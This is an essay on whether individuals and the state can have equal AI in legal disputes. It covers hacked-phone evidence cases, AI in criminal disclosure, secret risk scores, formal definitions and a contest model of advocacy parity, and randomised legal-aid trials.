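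Turkey's intelligence agency reduced its count of people who had downloaded ByLock from over a million to 215,000, then to 102,000 and finally to 91,000 (ECHR Blog, 2023). These revisions gave reason to check the underlying data. An advocate AI could spot a contradiction within a report on one user, but it could not establish from the report alone whether the original log entry was genuine or belonged to somebody else. In 2025 the Court found violations in the cases of another 239 people whose convictions relied on the app (Courthouse News, *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism*, 2025).

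### EncroChat

In the spring of 2020, French investigators used malware to collect data from users of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with more than 66,000 users worldwide. France shared the results with other countries, and by June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests (Lannier 2026, *EncroChat*). France treats the technical method as a defence secret. In 2022 its Constitutional Council upheld the secrecy rules, partly because an official must certify the "sincerity" of decrypted material. France's highest criminal court later held that the certification requirement did not apply to EncroChat, because investigators had captured the messages in readable form and decrypted nothing.

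Defendants abroad have struggled to find any court that will examine the hack. In April 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a German prosecutor could request the French data without a judge's order. It also held that courts should exclude evidence obtained this way if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, as the campaign group Fair Trials explains. The Berlin court that had referred the case then found the EncroChat evidence inadmissible, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*.

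The European Court of Human Rights has yet to decide whether such trials are fair. In September 2024 it rejected a complaint against France by two men facing prosecution in Britain, because they had not first gone to the French courts. It could next decide the question in the case of Murat Silgir, whom a Bremen court sentenced to twelve and a half years for drug trafficking, mainly on the basis of EncroChat messages. In *Silgir v. Germany (No. 2)* (2025), the court asked the parties whether he could examine the authenticity and quality of that evidence.

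National courts have started to disagree. In January 2026 a Spanish court held that fairness required access to the raw data from Sky ECC, a similar service, and an Italian judge excluded EncroChat messages because nobody could test the filtered version. Another Italian court, in Catanzaro, excluded Sky ECC evidence in October because the defendants could not challenge the French operation anywhere. Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026) reports that Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the CJEU, proposes that France must let foreign defendants challenge the interception there. Biondi does not think courts must automatically exclude such evidence, and the CJEU has not yet ruled. Even if it agrees with him, the defendants' lawyers may not get the technical details of the hack.

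The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), which represents defence lawyers, and Fair Trials made a submission to Strasbourg about ANOM, another phone network. In *Gert Raal & Margus Reudolph v. Estonia* (2026), they write that courts routinely ask defendants for concrete signs of error before ordering more disclosure, although those signs would be in the withheld material. Both organisations advocate for the defence, but their point is hard to answer. The reply in *Rook*, that a defendant knows his own messages, does not work well here, because a man who points to a missing EncroChat message admits that he used the phone. French judges have accepted that a defendant need not make this admission to challenge the hack.

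### AI and disclosure in England and Wales

Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. The police make the first selection of this material. In 2017 the rape trial of Liam Allan collapsed after his lawyers received messages from the complainant's phone that supported his account. The police had held the messages for months. A competent AI search for conversations between the two might have found them in minutes, which is a good argument for giving the police such tools.

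The barrister Jonathan Fisher KC reached a similar view in his official review of the rules, *Disclosure in the Digital Age*, which the Home Office published in March 2025. He supported wider use of AI to sift material and proposed closer supervision by judges in the heaviest cases, but did not favour giving the defence "the keys to the warehouse", meaning everything the police hold. The Serious Fraud Office had already tried using AI to pick out documents covered by lawyer–client confidentiality in its Rolls-Royce investigation, which ended in a settlement in 2017. That task is narrower than finding whatever might help a defendant whose arguments the prosecutor may not yet know.

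What an AI search finds depends on its instructions. If a prosecutor asks for messages about payments, the model may miss a joke showing that everyone knew the invoice was a mistake. The Icelandic judgment suggests a remedy. Under it, the defence should help define the search "criteria", which would now include the prompt. ECBA and Fair Trials complain that prosecutors often set these criteria alone in the cross-border cases.

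Checking a sample of the rejected documents is a good way to detect a filter that fails often, but it could easily miss the one message that would acquit a defendant. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen rejects and find nothing useful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the rejects are useful. In a pile of 20 million, that could still be up to 20,000 documents.

Disclosure also creates work for the defence. Since 2020, legal aid has paid lawyers a fixed fee for up to three hours spent on unused material, and an hourly rate beyond that. If the state uses AI to release 50,000 "possibly relevant" documents, it may comply with the law and still leave a small firm worse off, unless the firm has a search tool too.

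### Secret scores

A defendant may have every document in his case and still be unable to contest a number a program produced. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and it rated Loomis high risk. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated the weight the program gave each factor as a trade secret.

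In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records used to calculate his COMPAS score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also required future COMPAS reports to warn that the method is secret and may be biased against minorities. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they do not help a defendant show that his own score is wrong. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

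Checking the inputs is often not enough. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record who was refused parole after a poor COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his form, but because the weights were secret, he could not show how much difference it had made.

American law has since moved both towards and away from disclosure. A 2019 Idaho law stops the makers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's requests for information. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to let a defence expert examine the source code of a DNA analysis program, under a confidentiality order. Another New Jersey ruling, *State v. Arteaga* (2023), gave a defendant access to details of the facial recognition system that had led police to him, including its error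 rates. But in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction that relied on the DNA program from *Pickett*, although the defence had never seen its code. In Europe, more of the change has come from statutory rights to an explanation.

Source code is also less informative for newer systems. A machine-learning model's code mostly describes how it was trained and how it runs, while its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that no expert can interpret just by reading them. Being able to run the system may be more useful than reading its code. Rodríguez could have corrected the one answer and seen the new score without learning the formula. A claimant with a £4,000 overpayment notice could likewise ask the department to rerun its calculation with the right dates of employment. Her AI could work out which dates to try, but only the department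 can run the calculation.

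## What it would mean for two sides to have equal AI

If two sides use the same model but only one can search all 20 million e-mails, the other is far less likely to find the clerk's note. So anyone who wants "equal AI" has to say what should be equal. The general idea is capability parity, which means that the advocate AI and the state AI are equally able to do what their side needs. We can define it precisely in at least five ways.

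| Version | Parity holds if |
|---|---|
| Same model | Both sides use the same underlying model |
| Same budget | Both sides can spend the same amount on computing for the case |
| Equal scores | Both systems get the same score on a set of legal tasks |
| Exchange | Each side's chance of winning would stay the same if the two sides swapped systems |
| Merits | The result depends only on how strong each side's case is |

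### The same model

A rule that both sides use the same model would be easy to check, but a model is only part of a working system. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides the quality of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, into core intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and data, and disposition, such as how aggressively an agent negotiates. Two copies of one model start with the same core intelligence but can differ in everything else. A department can also run a thousand copies on a problem while a claimant runs one. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which discusses model output as evidence in court, warns that a model with web access or private transaction data will give different results from one without them.

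The claimant with the £4,000 notice could therefore use the same model as the department and still be at an unfair disadvantage, because she would have only her letter to give it.

The rule can also fail when the contest is fair. If the dispute is only about one month's wages, her payslip settles it, even if the department's model is two generations newer than hers.

### The same computing budget

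Lawyers for Clément Kayishema, whose genocide case came up earlier, asked for something like equal budgets in March 1997. They wanted the Rwanda tribunal (ICTR) to make the prosecution reveal how many lawyers, assistants and investigators it had used and what it had spent. They also wanted the prosecution limited at trial to the number of assistants allowed to the defence. The trial judges refused, and the appeal judges agreed.

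Equal computing budgets can leave two sides unequal when one has more work to do. If the department and the claimant each have £20 of computing, the department can spend it all on improving its submission because its records are already in order. The claimant's AI may spend the full £20 reconstructing three years of wages from bank statements and have nothing left for the argument. In a criminal case, the prosecutor may have more to do. Tracing payments through a bank's e-mails may take £10,000 of computing, while a defendant who was abroad at the time may need only £50 to find the boarding pass. The defendant's much smaller budget would not be unfair in that case.

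Spending is also a poor guide to quality. As Sharp and colleagues explain, extra agents that are similar tend to repeat each other's work, while a few varied agents can outperform a single stronger one. So a side with ten times the computing budget may get much less than ten times the advocacy.

### Equal scores on legal tasks

In October 2026, the testing firm Vals AI ran Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of legal tasks, and the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of them, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). With scores that low, two systems could both get 25% without passing any of the same tasks.

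A total score can also hide which side a system is good for. On a test with 50 tasks in building a case and 50 in finding flaws in one, a model might pass 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second, for a total of 50%. If both sides use this model, their scores are identical, but it can do 80% of the prosecutor's tasks and only 20% of the defendant's.

Real systems are better at some courtroom tasks than others. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compared AI in courtroom roles with the humans who had originally held them. In one case, the simulated prosecutor cited and explained several legal articles where the human had cited one. But on lawful questioning, which includes avoiding leading questions, raters preferred the simulated prosecutor in only 40% of cases.

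Even a test that suits the role measures the work an AI produces, not whether that work wins cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that American complaints with signs of AI drafting had more citations than others, yet courts dismissed them more often. Unequal scores can also be harmless, for example if the department's system scores 90% and the individual's scores 60%, but both can handle the one point in dispute.

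### Exchanging systems

Let P(X, Y) be the claimant's chance of winning when she uses system X and the department uses system Y. If she now has A and the department has B, the exchange version of parity holds when

P(A, B) = P(B, A).

This measure is better than a test score because it concerns results in actual disputes and doesn't require anyone to know who deserved to win. But someone has to decide what counts as part of the system. If the parties swap only software, the department keeps its records, but if they also swap access to those records, almost no existing arrangement would pass.

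Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran an experiment close to such a swap. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. AI advocates of varying quality wrote arguments for both sides, and other models acted as judges. They varied which advocate argued which side to measure how much the decision depended on the advocate. They point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. However, their judge models received a neutral summary of the facts, which a claimant facing a department can't count on.

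The exchange version is flawed because swapping identical systems changes nothing. Parity therefore holds automatically when both sides have the same system, even if that system is good at building cases and bad at finding flaws in them. Parity also holds before a tribunal that always believes the department, since no system would make any difference there.

A contest can also be fair when the two sides have unequal AI. Suppose a charity gives a claimant a specialist benefits tool that is better than the department's general model. She has a good case and wins 95% of the time with the tool, compared with 85% if she had used the department's model. The department still had the records and a full chance to answer, so it would be hard to call the contest unfair.

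### Results that follow the merits

*Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) defines justice in a lawsuit as a match between the defendant's degree of fault and the plaintiff's degree of success. This is closer than the other versions to what people want from a court. But it is hardly a form of parity, because a tribunal with good investigators could achieve it even if the claimant had no AI.

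The merits version also does not guarantee a fair hearing. Suppose the tribunal never reads the claimant's reply and upholds the £4,000 debt, which she does owe. The result follows the merits, but the tribunal did not consider her side. Suttle and Lillis identify two reasons for the old rule that a judge must hear the other side: it treats the party fairly, and it makes a correct answer more likely. The merits version covers only the second reason.

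The law sometimes deliberately lets results depart from the merits. A criminal court should acquit a guilty man if the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, and his trial is still fair. *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) shows this effect in a mathematical model of lawsuits. In one example, a plaintiff with a very strong case wins only 25% of the time because the standard of proof is close to the criminal one.

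### The argument that parity is incoherent

All five versions run into trouble partly because the two sides do different jobs. A critic could conclude that capability parity is impossible even to define:

1. A system is capable only in relation to some task.
2. Two systems can therefore be equally capable only if they have the same task, or if a common scale covers their different tasks.
3. The state and the individual have different tasks.
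4. No common scale covers those tasks.
5. So it means nothing to call the state AI and the advocate AI equally capable.

Premise 3 is true of most contests with the state. The ICTY (2005), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, relied on it in Naser Orić's case to explain why the defence need not get as much time as the prosecution. In a benefits dispute, the department has to reach a decision and justify it, while the claimant has to show she is entitled to the money. Premise 4 has some force, because nobody can say how many contradictions in a witness statement are worth one well-built chronology.

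Researchers could still compare AI systems that do different tasks by measuring how much each affects results. For example, they could put a hundred benefit disputes before the same tribunal, change only the claimant's AI, and count how many decisions change.

The appeal judges in Orić's case made a rough comparison between the two sides without saying what the right ratio was. The trial judges had limited Orić to 30 witnesses, and his lawyers calculated that he would have 27 days of testimony. The prosecution had had 50 witnesses and 100 days. The appeal judges found this "not remotely proportional" and considered the gap so large that Orić did not have to prove any specific harm.

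So premise 4 is false if it means that no comparison is possible. It is harder to say whether results can also show when the two sides are exactly equal, and answering that requires explaining how advocacy affects decisions.

### A simple model of a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock described contests as something like a lottery in which effort buys tickets. In the simplest version, a side that puts in three times as much effort as its opponent wins three times out of four. Hirshleifer and Osborne applied this approach to lawsuits and let the chance of winning depend on the truth as well. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give the formula, which for a person against the state becomes

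p = m·a^r / (m·a^r + (1 − m)·b^r).

Here p is her chance of winning, and m, for the merits, is the chance she would have if both sides had equal advocacy. Her side's advocacy is a and the state's is b. The number r measures how far advocacy sways the decision. If r is 0, advocacy makes no difference and p equals m. Tullock's version is the case where m is one half.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

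p / (1 − p) = m / (1 − m) × (a / b)^r.

Suppose a claimant has a fairly good case, so that m is 0.7 and her odds at equal advocacy are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. If the state has four times her advocacy and r is 1, her odds are divided by four, to 0.58, and her chance of winning falls to 37%. If r is only 0.25, the same advantage divides her odds by the fourth root of four, about 1.41, which leaves them at 1.65 and her chance of winning at 62%.

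| Her case and her advocacy | Chance if r = 1 | Chance if r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Good case (m = 0.7), state four times better | 37% | 62% |
| Good case, equal advocacy | 70% | 70% |
| Good case, she is four times better | 90% | 77% |
| Weak case (m = 0.3), state four times better | 10% | 23% |
| Weak case, equal advocacy | 30% | 30% |
| Weak case, she is four times better | 63% | 38% |

When r is 1, a fourfold advantage turns a weak case into a probable win, whichever side has it. Such a tribunal would often take money from people who don't owe it and let people with expensive systems keep money they do owe.

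The best argument for parity, also shown in the table, is that when advocacy is equal, p equals m whatever r is, so advocacy gives neither side an advantage. The only other way to get this result is to reduce r to zero, for example by having judges investigate for themselves.

A chance of winning equal to m may still fall well short of justice. Hirshleifer and Osborne's definition suits disputes in which a court can divide the loss in proportion to fault. But a claimant who owes nothing ought to win every time, and with a 70% chance she loses three times in ten, even against an equally equipped opponent. She then needs better evidence, which raises m.

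### If both sides improve

If a and b both increase tenfold, the tens cancel and her chance stays the same, but the two sides have paid for ten times as much advocacy.

They may well choose to do so. Suppose each side stands to gain or lose the same sum V, pays the same price for advocacy, and keeps spending until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra cost. Guerra and colleagues show that both sides then spend the same amount, which in the notation used here is r × m × (1 − m) × V. For the £4,000 debt, with m at 0.7 and r at 1, that comes to £840 a side, though few people on benefits have that much to spend. If AI then makes advocacy ten times cheaper for both sides, each buys ten times as much, still spends £840, and wins as often as before. If the price falls to a quarter for the department alone, the department ends up with four times her advocacy and her chance of winning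 drops to 37%.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make the same argument about real lawsuits in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. Because legal work is valuable only to the extent that it is better than the other side's, they expect AI to raise the amount of work needed for the same outcome. They cite digital document search, which should have cut the cost of American litigation, but lawyers responded by requesting more documents and overwhelming their opponents with them. A lawyers' association estimated that the parties handed over more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

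One reply is that more work on both sides helps the judge find the right answer. An experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. People judged which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic was true, then saw a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when only one AI argued, for a statement that might be true or false. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance.

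The contest formula leaves out this kind of improvement because it gives m whenever advocacy is equal, however much or little each side has. But the experiment is weak evidence about tribunals. The topics were scientific, the researchers arranged for about half the people to start from a false belief, and 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The experiment also compared debate with no debate, rather than a little advocacy with a lot. A tribunal probably benefits from a competent argument from each side, but probably not from the hundredth page of it.

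### What the model leaves out

Part of the incoherence argument still holds because nobody can observe m. Suppose that people with a certain kind of benefit dispute win 37% of the time. That could be because they have good cases (m = 0.7) but face a department with four times their advocacy, or because they have weaker cases (m = 0.37) and face a department with no more advocacy than they have.

A change is much easier to measure. If the same claimants get a better AI and their chance rises from 37% to 54%, their odds have doubled, whatever m was. So researchers can measure how much more one system helps people than another, but they can't tell from the results alone whether the remaining losses come from weak cases or weak advocacy.

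Swapping the two sides' AI systems would show whether the sides have equal AI only if each system were as good at the claimant's job as at the state's. If both systems are better at one side's job, a swap can leave the results unchanged even though the other side is far behind. "More equal" and "grossly unequal" therefore have clear meanings, but "equal" has one only for a particular kind of case before a particular kind of tribunal, and only after somebody has independently judged how strong the cases were.

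The formula also assumes that more advocacy never hurts. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used AI models as jurors and found that a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt him. Similarly, a self-represented litigant who files 60 pages may make her one good point harder to find.

Another doubtful assumption is that enough advocacy beats any case. If the state's advocacy is a hundred times a claimant's and r is 1, a claimant with a good case wins only 2% of the time, even if a payslip proves her right. Osório and Luppi wrote a different formula to avoid this, in which each side's arguments have a fixed strength between one half and one, and the opponent can exploit whatever is weak in them. If her arguments have a strength of 0.9 and the department's 0.6, she wins 65% of the time at equal effort, 50% against four times her effort, and never less than 40% however much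 effort the department makes. This seems more realistic for disputes about documents, though the standard formula may fit better when everything depends on whom the tribunal believes.

Finally, the formula treats m as fixed, although disclosure can change it suddenly. The values of r here are only illustrative, and trials of legal help give a better idea of how much advocacy matters in practice.

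### Parity or adequacy

The alternative to parity is adequacy, the standard in *Airey*, which courts have mostly preferred when the remedy costs money. Its moral advantage is that more help always counts towards it, whereas parity can be reached by weakening the stronger side. Kayishema's lawyers sought parity this way when they tried to limit the prosecution's assistants.

Levelling down is sometimes sensible. If both sides spend £840 on a contest and the extra work doesn't make the decision any more accurate, a limit of £84 each would save £1,512 without changing either side's chances. But the state uses AI for more than argument. A department that couldn't use AI to check its own calculations might send out more wrong notices, and claimants would then be contesting, on equal terms, debts that should never have existed. It would be more sensible to limit the AI that writes the department's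 submissions than the AI that checks its figures.

The weakness of adequacy is that a fixed amount of help can lose its value as the other side improves. Suppose the claimant's advocacy stays at a level that once matched the department's, while the department's rises to four times and then sixteen times that level. If r is 1, her chance of winning falls from 70% to 37% to 13%. If r is 0.25, it falls from 70% to 62% to 54%. A decent AI will therefore remain adequate for years where advocacy barely affects decisions, but where advocacy affects them a lot, help that ignores the opponent soon stops being adequate in any useful sense.

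Someone also has to decide how much help is enough. One workable definition is that help is enough if better help would rarely change the result. If advocacy starts out equal in the claimant's good case, doubling the quality of her AI would raise her chance of winning from 70% to 74% if r is 0.25, and to 82% if r is 1. By this definition, her AI would probably be adequate before the first tribunal but not the second.

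The war crimes tribunals used both standards together. In Orić's case, the ICTY required the defence's time to be objectively adequate for presenting his case and proportional to the prosecution's. *Time allocated to Defence case*, from the tribunals' successor body, the IRMCT, reproduces a later ruling that judges may abuse their discretion if they set the defence's time by arithmetic alone. Radovan Karadžić, the former Bosnian Serb leader, complained about his 300 hours, although the prosecution had the same number. According to the IRMCT's *Objective adequacy*, the appeal judges rejected his complaint, noting that a proportional share is often smaller than the prosecution's.

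Combining an adequacy standard with a comparison to the department's system seems better than using either alone. The adequacy standard protects a claimant when the department is as badly equipped as she is. Even a rough comparison protects her when the department's system is much better than hers.

### Access to AI as a matter of justice

Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility of a more general right to "universal basic agency". They draw on the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society must distribute primary goods fairly. These are things that people need whatever they want from life, such as liberties, opportunities and income. An AI agent that can fill in forms, give advice and negotiate might be a primary good too, because it helps with almost any plan. Everyone would then be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, "even if others can deploy more powerful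 or more numerous systems".

This is an adequacy standard for life in general. Sharp and colleagues offer it as an idea for research and leave open how good the guaranteed agent should be and whether governments should run it or subsidise private ones. It is a promising way to think about someone who can't work out which benefits to claim, because her claim gets no worse when a richer person has a better agent.

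A guaranteed minimum fits disputes with the state less well, because it does not remove the advantage of having better or more agents. Much of *Agentic Inequality* concerns direct competition between agents, in which the side with that advantage gains at the other's expense.

Rawls's theory could also support a stronger demand, depending on which kind of primary good an advocate AI is. Rawls allowed inequalities of income if they benefited the worst-off, but he required basic liberties to be equal, and he included the rights that belong to the rule of law among those liberties. If an advocate AI is like income, a basic version for everyone may be enough. If people come to need one for a fair hearing, it begins to look like part of a basic liberty, and unequal access becomes much harder to justify.

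Even equal access to AI would be equality only among citizens, since Rawls's primary goods are a way to compare citizens with each other. As in *Ross v. Moffitt*, the comparison leaves out the state. If every citizen had the same excellent agent, both rich and poor claimants could still be far behind the government department.

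## What trials of legal aid show about the value of an advocate

The contest formula does not show how much advocacy affects real decisions. Researchers have tested this by offering free lawyers to some people and not others, mostly in American eviction courts and benefit hearings. In some trials the help made no detectable difference, but in one it nearly halved the share of tenants who lost their homes.

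### Why researchers draw lots

People who have a lawyer also differ in other ways from people who don't. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, describe a "Go-Getter" who is turned away by one legal aid office and finds a lawyer elsewhere. Her persistence probably helps her win too, so simply comparing people with and without lawyers would overstate the lawyer's effect. Lawyers also bias the comparison when they pick the strongest cases. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of such comparisons in civil disputes and trusted almost none of them, though they point out that an untrustworthy result may still be right.

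A lottery avoids this problem because chance decides who gets help, so both groups have about the same mix of persistent people and strong cases. But researchers can randomise only the offer. They cannot make people accept a lawyer or stop them from finding one elsewhere. The effect of the offer is what a legal aid office needs to know when it decides whether to keep a programme going. Someone wondering whether to get a lawyer wants to know the effect of having one. If the offer changes results only by getting more people a lawyer, then

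effect of having a lawyer = effect of the offer / rise in the share of people with a lawyer.

*Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports a Memphis trial in which offering tenants a lawyer raised the share with one of the programme's lawyers by 61 percentage points and cut the share with an eviction judgment by 13.9 points. Dividing 13.9 by 0.61 gives a reduction of about 23 points for tenants who had a lawyer because of the offer. The paper reports 22.5, from a slightly different calculation. The figure may not hold for tenants who ignored the offer.

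### Unemployment appeals in Boston

Greiner and Pattanayak ran their own trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a law office that students run under teachers' supervision. Between 2008 and 2010, 207 people asked the Bureau for help with an unemployment benefit appeal. A state official had already ruled on each claim, and a judge would now hear it afresh. The opponent was usually the former employer, whose taxes rise when former staff claim successfully. The Bureau offered representation to 78 people, chosen by lottery, and gave the other 129 a list of other providers.

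Claimants with an offer won 76% of their cases, and the rest won 72%. The 95% interval for the difference, based on the lottery alone, runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. Greiner and Pattanayak prefer an estimate with some statistical adjustment, which lowers the top of the interval to 9. The offer also lengthened the average time from interview to decision from 37 days to 53. That delay hurts claimants who are waiting for money they are owed. But 38% of the claimants were already receiving benefits and defending them against an employer's appeal. For them, delay meant more weeks of payments, which the state would try to recover if they lost.

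Greiner and Pattanayak give three possible reasons why they found no effect. The people who phoned the Bureau may have been unusually capable or had unusually good cases. Callers who were appealing against a refusal and received no offer won 65% of the time, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. The judges also questioned witnesses first and may have taken extra care with people who had no lawyer. Finally, the issues may have been easy enough for claimants to manage.

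The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of having a lawyer than about the effect of being offered one. About 39% of the people who received no offer found a representative anyway, and more than 90% of those who received an offer were represented, so the offer changed representation for only about half the group. If having a lawyer added ten percentage points to a client's chances, the gap between the groups would be about five points, which is roughly the gap in the data. For the effect of having a representative, Greiner and Pattanayak report an interval from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which they call useless.

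Many legal aid lawyers disliked the study. Selbin, Charn and colleagues, who have spent most of their careers in legal aid, collect the objections in *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice* (2012). Some critics said that the trial should have tested actual representation instead of an offer of it, and practitioners instead of students. Others thought that legal aid offices could not spare time for research, or feared that a poor result would help politicians who wanted to abolish legal aid funding.

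The complaint about offers has some merit, because many people in the control group found help. The complaint about students is weaker. Few experienced lawyers take these badly paid cases, so closely supervised Harvard students were probably about the best help a claimant could expect.

Selbin and colleagues accept the result and suggest an explanation. Boston's employment lawyers had spent decades pressing the benefits agency to treat claimants properly, and people who appeared alone may have benefited from that work. If so, the trial measured what one more advocate adds to a system that advocates had already improved. An agency that faced no lawyers for ten years might treat people worse.

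### Two eviction courts in Massachusetts

*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012) compares two trials that Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy ran with people facing eviction, mostly tenants and a few former homeowners. Both trials used a lottery to decide who was offered full representation by a legal aid lawyer and who got limited help. In the District Court trial, limited help meant a two- to three-hour class where lawyers helped people fill out their court forms. In the Housing Court trial, it meant a shorter class or a meeting, plus access to a "lawyer for the day", who negotiated for tenants at the courthouse but did not speak for them before the judge.

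| | District Court, full help | District Court, limited help | Housing Court, full help | Housing Court, limited help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 76 | 53 | 85 | 99 |
| Lost the home | 34% | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Months of rent saved | 9.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Demanded a jury trial | 81% | 74% | 18% | 9% |
| Motions before judgment, per case | 1.4 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the District Court, the offer of a full lawyer roughly tripled a tenant's odds of keeping her home. The size of the effect is uncertain because the trial was small. A standard calculation from its figures gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 45 percentage points for the increase in the share of tenants who kept their homes. In the Housing Court, an effect of more than nine percentage points in either direction was unlikely, even though the full-help group averaged 12.4 hours of lawyers' time and the limited-help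 group about 1.7.

A little help may have been enough in the Housing Court. Greiner and colleagues take this possibility seriously but are uneasy about it, because both Housing Court groups did about as badly as the District Court tenants who had no lawyer. They suggest several other causes, but warn that cases were not randomly assigned to the two courts.

The District Court's legal aid office wrote to tenants who had been sued and entered into the study only cases where it thought full representation by a lawyer would change the result. The Housing Court's office waited for tenants to call and did not screen cases this way. The Housing Court also employed mediators who investigated the facts, proposed terms and predicted what the judge would do. Almost every dispute had to go through them, and only 7 of the 137 cases that reached the court had a hearing with evidence. The legal aid lawyers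 in the District Court filed motions and demanded juries, which take up a landlord's time and money, while those in the Housing Court tried to stay on good terms with everyone.

The screening probably matters a great deal. The 28-point effect was measured in cases that experienced lawyers had picked because they expected to make a difference, so the average tenant would presumably gain less.

### New York and Memphis

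*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Frankel and colleagues, 2001) reports an earlier trial in Manhattan, which randomly divided 268 tenants equally between an offer of a lawyer and no offer. Judges gave final judgment against 22% of the tenants who had lawyers and 51% of those who did not. These figures group tenants by whether they had a lawyer, not by whether they were offered one, so differences between the tenants may explain part of the gap. About 44% of the tenants in the offer group did not get a lawyer, mainly because the programme at first tried to sort cases by need.

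The Memphis trial, which began in 2022, is much larger. Caspi and Rafkin compared 307 tenants who were offered a lawyer with 833 who were not. In the surrounding county, 91% of landlords have a lawyer in eviction cases, compared with 5% of tenants. Legal representation reduced the share of tenants with an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points (95% interval about 13 to 32), from a base of 61%.

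For the first part of the trial, Memphis also had a $100 million fund that paid tenants' overdue rent. While the fund was open, a lawyer cut judgments by 37 percentage points. After it closed at the end of 2022, the estimated cut was 8 points, with an interval from a cut of about 22 points to a rise of about 6. The closure was not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time, but Caspi and Rafkin had registered this comparison beforehand and found no other change that would explain the smaller effect.

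The lawyers' work helps explain the result. In Proof Over Precedent's podcast interview *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), Caspi explains that the programme told lawyers to ask for a postponement first. They then sought rental assistance while it was available and looked for legal defences, which are few in Tennessee because a tenant who owes any rent can face eviction. While the assistance fund was open, a lawyer could offer the landlord quick payment in return for dropping the case. Without the fund, lawyers still prevented many judgments in the first 30 days, but most of those tenants seem to have lost later.

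Tenants still valued the lawyers. After the fund had closed, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash, with a chance that they would receive what they chose. About 42% preferred the lawyer to $1,000, although their average income was about $1,400 a month. More of them gave relief from stress as a reason (63%) than the hope that a lawyer would fight the eviction in court (39%), and a trial that measures only court judgments would miss that relief.

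### When the state is the opponent

Landlords and employers are private opponents. Randomised evidence on contests with the state is rare, and the best of it is more than fifty years old. Stapleton and Teitelbaum's *In Defense of Youth* (1972) reports an experiment that randomly offered lawyers to children accused of delinquency in two American courts, which it calls "Zenith" and "Gotham". According to a summary by Greiner and colleagues, the offer reduced findings of delinquency in Zenith from 56% to 40%. About 39% of the Zenith children without an offer found a lawyer anyway, and 18% of those with an offer had none, so the formula above suggests that having a lawyer reduced the risk of a delinquency finding by about 37 percentage points.

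In Gotham, the offer made no discernible difference. Stapleton and Teitelbaum thought this was because the court was so informal, and its judges so dominant, that lawyers felt unable to insist on the children's rights, such as the right to remain silent or to exclude hearsay.

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared public defenders with court-appointed private lawyers in Philadelphia murder cases. The court assigned roughly every fifth defendant to the public defender's office and the rest to private lawyers. Assignment by rotation is nearly as good as random assignment if nobody manipulates the order. The public defenders' clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to get a life sentence, and their expected time in prison was 24% shorter. The public defenders worked in teams with investigators, while the private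 lawyers worked largely alone for low flat fees. Every defendant in the study had a qualified lawyer, so the difference in outcomes comes from how much the lawyer could do.

Two other studies of contests with the state are not randomised. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, studied applicants for disability benefits from the US Social Security Administration. To limit selection bias, they used differences in how active disability law firms were across places and years. Having a representative from the start raised the chance of an award at the first decision by 23 percentage points and shortened the whole process by nearly a year, but had no detectable effect on who eventually got benefits. The representatives mostly brought forward awards that claimants would otherwise have won on appeal, which matters a lot to someone too ill to work.

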